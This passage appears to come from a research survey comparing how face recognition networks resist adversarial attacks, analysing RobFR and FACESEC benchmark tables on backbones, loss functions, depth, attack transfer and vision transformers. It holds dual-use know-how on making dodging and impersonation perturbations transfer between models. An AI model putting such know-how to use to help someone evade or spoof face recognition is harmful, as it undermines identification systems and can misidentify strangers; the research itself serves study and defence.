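The choice of goal doesn't determine how well a tool works. Two other tools that impersonate a chosen stranger, TIP-IM and DiffAM, prevented 49.6% and 48.8% of matches, more than the dodging version of Clip2Protect. Kwon and Zhang's tool, MASQUE, prevented 84.9% by adding makeup that lowers the similarity to a second photograph of the same person, and 72.0% without that photograph. MASQUE also uses a different image generator from the older tools, so dodging may not account for all of its lead.

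Dodging is worth measuring even if it isn't easier than impersonation, because it is what the user wants. A tool that achieves it by making the user look like a stranger would still count as successful. The concern about abuse is a separate reason to avoid chosen targets. Dodging can also harm a stranger, since a search that always returns its closest match will name someone else when it fails to find the user, but the user can't choose who that will be.

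## Does network architecture decide robustness?

FACESEC's results support the claim that an attacker gains a lot by knowing which architecture the target uses, though shared starting weights may explain part of the gain. Whether some architectures resist attack better than others, regardless of what the attacker knows, is a separate question. A network could be the hardest of all to fool and still become much easier to fool once an attacker learns its architecture.

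Yang and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that architecture matters more for robustness than the loss function, and that larger networks resist attack better. Tong and colleagues, who also ran a benchmark, write that "the ArcFace architecture tends to be more robust than the others". The tables in both papers support weaker versions of these conclusions.

### Backbone and loss function in RobFR

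Eight of the fifteen ordinary networks in RobFR use CosFace's loss and differ in backbone. For each of them, the table gives the median size of the smallest change that succeeded under the iterative L-infinity attack with full access to the network, measured in levels out of 255.

| Backbone, with CosFace's loss | Parameters (millions) | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFace | 1.2 | 1.44 | 0.94 |
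| ShuffleNetV1 | 1.5 | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 1.8 | 1.23 | 0.84 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.9 | 1.17 | 0.91 |
| MobileNet | 3.8 | 1.22 | 0.83 |
| Sphere20 | 22.7 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| ResNet50 | 40.3 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| IResNet50 | 43.6 | 1.78 | 1.09 |

Five networks share the IResNet50 backbone and differ in loss.

| Loss, with the IResNet50 backbone | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.66 | 1.41 |
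| SphereFace | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| AM-Softmax | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| CosFace | 1.78 | 1.09 |
| ArcFace | 1.72 | 1.25 |

The backbone matters more for dodging, and the loss matters more for impersonation. For dodging, the medians span 0.61 levels across backbones and 0.37 across losses, while for impersonation they span 0.32 and 0.49. The same pattern holds in all seven combinations of attack and norm that Yang and colleagues report, so their general claim is true for only one of the attacker's two goals.

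All of these differences are tiny beside the usual budget of 8, or the median of about 10 that adversarial training achieved.

### Two names for one loss

The AM-Softmax network complicates the comparison, because AM-Softmax and CosFace's loss have the same formula. During training, the network scores each photograph against every person in the training set. If θ is the angle between the photograph's embedding and the direction that represents a person, the score is

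s · (cos θ − m) for the right person, and s · cos θ for everyone else.

The margin m lowers the correct person's score, so the network has to place the embedding well inside that person's region to get a low loss. The scale s controls how sharply the loss reacts to score differences.

These two networks share a backbone and a formula, but their dodging medians are 1.41 and 1.78, the lowest and highest of all the losses. They may have been trained with different values of s and m, or differed in some other part of training. Training the same design twice can apparently change the result as much as switching to another loss. Yang and colleagues report one trained network per combination, so the backbone figures could also include such variation.

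Without the AM-Softmax network, the loss functions span a range of 0.28 levels for dodging and 0.32 for impersonation. The backbone then still matters more than the loss function for dodging, but the two matter equally for impersonation.

The threshold also affects both tables, since a loss that shifts it can make a network look robust on one goal and weak on the other. Adding a network's two medians roughly cancels this effect. The sums range from 2.05 to 2.87 across backbones and from 2.33 to 3.07 across losses, so the two factors seem about equally important. Without the AM-Softmax network, the range across losses narrows to 2.75 to 3.07. The evidence that the backbone matters more than the loss is therefore fairly good, provided that the AM-Softmax network's result is an accident of training.

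### Large networks or good designs?

The backbones differ in size as well as design. Five have fewer than 4 million parameters and the other three have more than 22 million. Across all eight, size correlates with the dodging median at about 0.85, but this mostly reflects the gap between the two largest networks and the rest.

Among networks of similar size, the backbone matters much less. The dodging medians span 0.27 levels across the five small networks and differ by 0.19 between ResNet50 and IResNet50. Both figures are smaller than the 0.37 span across losses, all of which Yang and colleagues tested at a single network size. Much of the apparent effect of architecture could therefore be due to size.

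Network size doesn't fully explain robustness. MobileFace, the smallest network in the benchmark, was harder to dodge than the Sphere20 network with CosFace's loss, which has 19 times as many parameters. It was also harder to dodge than FaceNet, SphereFace and the AM-Softmax network. This contradicts Yang and colleagues' statement that lightweight models do worse in all white-box and black-box settings. To separate the effects of size and design, the benchmark would have needed small and large versions of the same backbones.

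FACESEC includes such a test, because its three ArcFace systems differ only in depth, with 18, 50 and 101 layers. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of impersonation attacks with full access to the closed-set systems.

| Attack | IResNet18 | IResNet50 | IResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100 | 87 | 96 |
| Glasses | 89 | 67 | 58 |
| Stickers | 94 | 58 | 50 |
| Face mask | 77 | 60 | 73 |

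Increasing the depth from 18 to 50 layers lowered the success rates of all four attacks by 13 to 36 points, more than sampling error can explain. Going from 50 to 101 layers brought no clear benefit. Attacks using glasses and stickers succeeded slightly less often, within the margin of error for 100 photographs, while those using noise and masks succeeded more often.

The gain from 18 to 50 layers may also overstate the robustness of deeper networks, because Tong and colleagues stopped the wearable attacks after 200 rounds and an attack on a deeper network may need more. The open-set results show little benefit from depth, with similar success rates for shared glasses on all three networks.

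### Are ArcFace models more robust?

"ArcFace" is the name of a loss function, so "the ArcFace architecture" in Tong and colleagues' summary refers to the IResNet backbones. The three systems with these backbones also differ from VGGFace and FaceNet in their loss and original training data, so even a consistent lead in robustness would not show whether architecture, loss or training data was responsible.

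The lead is not consistent. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for several of FACESEC's tests, so lower figures mean a more robust system.

| Test | VGGFace | FaceNet | ArcFace models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set dodging, glasses shared by 20 people | 23 | 62 | 2–8 |
| Closed-set impersonation, glasses, full knowledge | 95 | 99 | 58–89 |
| Open-set dodging, glasses shared by 20 people | 100 | 100 | 62–67 |
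| Closed-set dodging, mask shared by 20 people | 56 | 91 | 67–72 |
| Closed-set dodging, noise, nothing known | 40 | 83 | 81–87 |
| Open-set dodging, stickers shared by 20 people | 100 | 90 | 97–99 |

(The last row leaves out the probable misprint for ArcFace50.)

The ArcFace models resisted glasses clearly better than VGGFace in all three tests. Shared masks succeeded less often against VGGFace than against any ArcFace model, at 56% compared with 67% for ArcFace101. That gap is within sampling error, and the ArcFace101 figure may be a copying mistake, so it is safer to conclude that the ArcFace models had no advantage over VGGFace here than that they were worse.

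VGGFace's much larger lead against noise comes from the test in which the attacker knew nothing about the target model. It may have looked robust there because the four surrogate models included two close relatives of each ArcFace model but none of VGGFace. When the attacker had full knowledge, dodging attacks with noise succeeded 94% of the time against VGGFace and 96% to 100% of the time against the ArcFace models.

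RobFR suggests that the loss function contributes little to any advantage the ArcFace models have. On the same backbone, replacing softmax with ArcFace's loss raised the median dodging change from 1.66 to 1.72 and lowered the impersonation change from 1.41 to 1.25. The backbone or the training data is a more likely explanation, at least for faint noise.

### Why attacks transfer within a family

A single-step attack shows why a similar surrogate helps. The attacker moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of the surrogate's gradient. If g is the target's gradient, the distance D between the two embeddings in the target changes by approximately

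ε · ‖g‖₁ · (2q − 1),

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g, and q is the share of that sum at positions where the two gradients have the same sign. If the gradients always agree, q is 1 and the attack works as well as one with full access. If they agree only by chance, q is 0.5 and the attack does nothing.

Partial agreement is enough for an attack to transfer. With full access, the single-step attack needed a median change of 1.97 levels to dodge ArcFace. A transferred step with a budget of 8 levels therefore needs only about a quarter of that attack's effect per level, which requires a q of about 0.62. This calculation assumes a constant gradient, which is only roughly true, but it shows why attacks often transfer between networks that are far from identical.

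Networks built from the same parts are likely to agree more. Yang and colleagues found that adversarial images computed on other networks easily fooled MobileNet and ShuffleNet, and suggest that this is because many of the networks build on the residual unit. A residual unit adds a correction F(x) to its input x and passes on the sum. ResNet and IResNet also consist of such units.

An attack may not transfer even between networks of the same family, though. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2024) computed impersonation noise of up to 10 levels on MobileFace and tested it on other face networks at a false match rate of 0.1%. The table gives success rates in percent. IRSE50 and IR152 are both residual networks.

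| Attack computed on | IRSE50 | IR152 | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One MobileFace model | 73.4 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Many differently trained copies | 91.3 | 35.9 | 67.9 |
| The same copies, made harder to fool | 98.2 | 67.7 | 90.8 |

IRSE50 was about fourteen times as easy to fool as IR152, although the two belong to the same architecture family. Shared training data or a similar loss might matter as much as shared building blocks.

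The second row shows how much depends on the surrogate's particular weights. Zhou and colleagues trained further copies of the surrogate, some from the existing weights and some from random ones, saved versions at several stages of training, and attacked all of these at once. In the third row, they also adjusted the copies' internal values during the attack to make each copy harder to fool. Success on FaceNet rose from 7.5% to 90.8% without the attacker learning anything about FaceNet. Much of the original failure must therefore have come from noise fitted too closely to one trained model.

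This also explains why a transfer test is a poor way to rank architectures. FaceNet's unusual design protects it only from attackers who use the wrong surrogate. In RobFR, attacks made on the other networks transferred to FaceNet least, but with full access, the median change needed to dodge it was 1.17, among the lowest of the fifteen networks. Its strict threshold makes dodging easier, however, and for impersonation it had the second-highest median.

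### Transformers and convolutional networks

Almost all the networks so far are convolutional, which means that they slide small filters over the image and build up from local detail. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch draw on every other from the first layer. It computes three lists of numbers for each patch, a query q, a key k and a value v, and combines them by self-attention:

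softmax( q · kᵀ / √D ) · v,

where D is the length of a key. The result for each patch is a weighted average of all the patches' values, with the largest weights on patches whose keys match its query.

Early studies suggested that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. *MIMIR* (2023) credits Benz and colleagues with this finding. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that, among networks of equal size, convolutional networks were more robust to a single-step attack but transformers were more robust to PGD.

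*In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) explains that many early comparisons set large transformers with extensive prior training against smaller convolutional networks. Bai and colleagues corrected this in 2021 by comparing ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar capacity. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (Zhao, Proshkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Bai's group also trained the convolutional network with the transformer's recipe, including its optimiser and its random alterations of the training images. The transformer then lost its advantage against adversarial attacks, but kept its advantage on unfamiliar images that nobody had altered to mislead it, which is a separate kind of robustness.

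Attackers with full access to the network can defeat both transformers and convolutional networks. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) found such attacks extremely effective against transformers. Which design is more robust can also depend on how the image is changed. Mondal and Jagtap cite an experiment that split images into waves and shifted the waves' positions (their phase) without changing their strength. Transformers lost more accuracy than convolutional networks, even when the changes were too slight to see.

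Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured transfer between the two designs in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They computed noise of up to 16 levels on ResNet-50 for 1,000 photographs of everyday objects. The table gives the percentage of these photographs that other networks misclassified under the momentum attack and a stronger one called GRA.

| Target | Type | Momentum | GRA |
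|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 57.9 | 84.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | Convolutional | 53.4 | 83.5 |
| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | 37.4 | 81.9 |
| ViT | Transformer | 14.5 | 46.3 |
| PiT | Transformer | 22.5 | 61.9 |
| Visformer | Transformer | 26.2 | 72.9 |
| Swin | Transformer | 28.1 | 70.9 |

The momentum attack averaged a 50% success rate on the convolutional networks and 23% on the transformers. GRA raised these averages to 83% and 63%, so a better attack closes much of the relative gap.

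The gap also depends on the direction of transfer. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) and *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that images computed on transformers fooled convolutional networks more often than the reverse. The second study suggests that noise made on a convolutional network mainly disturbs local detail, which transformers are less sensitive to. With the method in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025), images computed on Swin fooled ResNet-50 85.2% of the time and VGG-16 90.1%.

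Mondal and Jagtap suggest combining the two designs, since one perturbation is unlikely to fool both. In face verification, the benefit would depend on the attacker's goal. If both networks have to accept a pair, an impersonator must fool both, but a dodging attacker needs to fool only one. An attacker could also craft the perturbation using one surrogate of each design.

### Transformers trained on faces

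All the evidence in the last few paragraphs comes from general image classification. For faces, *Face Transformer for Recognition* (Zhong and Deng, 2021) provides a fairly well-matched comparison, but only against ready-made images. Zhong and Deng trained transformers and a convolutional ResNet-100, all with 63 to 65 million parameters, on the same photographs with CosFace's loss.

The attack images came from TALFW, a version of LFW that the same researchers had built a year earlier. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition* (Zhong and Deng, 2020) computed the noise on convolutional surrogates and switched off random parts of the surrogate in every round to keep the noise from depending on any one part. The images also fooled services from Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Face++. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

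| Training photographs | Network | LFW | TALFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | ResNet-100 | 99.8 | 64.9 |
| | Four transformers | 99.8 | 70.1–74.9 |
| CASIA-WebFace | ResNet-100 | 99.6 | 53.2 |
| | Two transformers | 97.3–97.4 | 83.1–84.0 |

The transformers did better with both training sets, by 5 to 10 points with the larger one and about 30 with the smaller. Zhong and Deng don't take this as evidence of special robustness, because the attack images were generated on convolutional networks. The results are consistent with the weak transfer found on general images, but they don't show how well the transformers would resist noise computed on a transformer.

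Zhong and Deng also blacked out random parts of the faces. As the covered area grew, the transformers lost more accuracy than ResNet-100, so this test gives no reason to expect transformers to resist adversarial glasses or masks better. The evidence is only indirect, because a black area is a much weaker attack than a designed pattern.

The face paint test by Borsukiewicz and colleagues included two transformers, TransFace and SwinFace. They were the most accurate of the ten networks on generated images of painted faces, although TransFace was the network used to design the paint pattern. On real painted faces, TransFace came fifth and SwinFace fourth. The ten networks also differed in training data, so even a consistent lead would have been hard to attribute to the transformer design.

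A full-access attack on Zhong and Deng's networks would be a more direct test. They have released their transformer models, and RobFR's search for the smallest successful change could run on those and on a matching ResNet-100.
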